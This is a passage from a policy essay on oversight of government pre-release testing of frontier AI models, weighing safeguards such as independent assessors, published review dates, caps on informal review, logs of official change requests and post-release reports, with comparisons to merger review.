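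The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on errors. The NSA director sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, but government agencies would keep the final decision. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

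These research centres do not depend on money from AI developers, which is an advantage over auditors that developers hire. They are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and the NSA belongs to that department. Their assessments could also remain classified, so the public might see no more than it does now. According to the proposal, another assessor would add time, and the informal stage would get longer if no deadline covered that time.

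### What safeguards would reveal

Publishing the date of first contact would show how long a review really took. This would work less well for AI than for mergers, because leading developers talk to government testers all the time under standing agreements, so it would be hard to say which conversation was the first about a particular model. The date on which testers first used any version of the model would be clearer, and their access logs would already contain it. Developers and testers could still avoid creating this record by relying on demonstrations, in which the company operates the model while officials watch. Publishing the date of the first demonstration as well would mostly prevent this.

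Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two durations for each new generation of models: how long the developer took to build it and how long independent testers took to complete a review defined in advance. They expect companies to manipulate both, for instance by starting the clock on development late or declaring a review complete too soon. They want an independent supervisor to keep the records and publish any change in how it measures the durations. They warn that a review's length doesn't establish its quality, so the durations would indicate pressure on testers rather than the safety of a model.

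A cap on the informal stage would directly limit delay, but it would reveal little unless officials also published the date they began counting. The UK's 40-day target for merger talks shows how officials could get around a cap, since the CMA starts counting only when it has a satisfactory draft. AI testers could likewise delay the start by asking for more documents before they accept a model. The law would also have to specify what happens when the cap is reached. If the formal clock started automatically, a developer might withhold information until then. The law would therefore need an exception for missing material, and testers would decide when to use it.

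A log of the changes officials request would show how much influence they have. The five senators asked the administration how it records informal requests for changes, particularly when a company faces the threat of export controls. With such a log, outsiders could have learned whether the government approved OpenAI's first GPT-5.6 customers or only received their names. Some entries would describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit, so a public version might give only the type of request, its date and whether the company agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose decision records whose existence could not be classified, even if their contents were.

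Officials could evade a log by making suggestions over the phone, or by asking questions until the company worked out what they wanted. Requiring both sides to record requests within a day or two would make this riskier, because a request that appeared in only one log would stand out. But this requirement could not reveal changes a company made to its model because it expected an objection.

A public report some months after release would reveal the most. It could give the dates, the main findings, the changes and any remaining disagreement. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to publish the evaluators' findings and explain how they responded. Khan thinks the exceptions that OpenAI allows elsewhere for security and trade secrets are broad enough to cover almost anything. He wants developers to file an unredacted version of their safety reports with a regulator. Without a fixed date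 and a legal duty to publish, officials could stop issuing reports, as CAISI did in 2026.

Reports triggered by a release would miss any model that a developer abandoned after private warnings, just as merger statistics miss deals that companies drop before filing. An annual count of the models testers received, including those never released, would at least show how many the reports left out.
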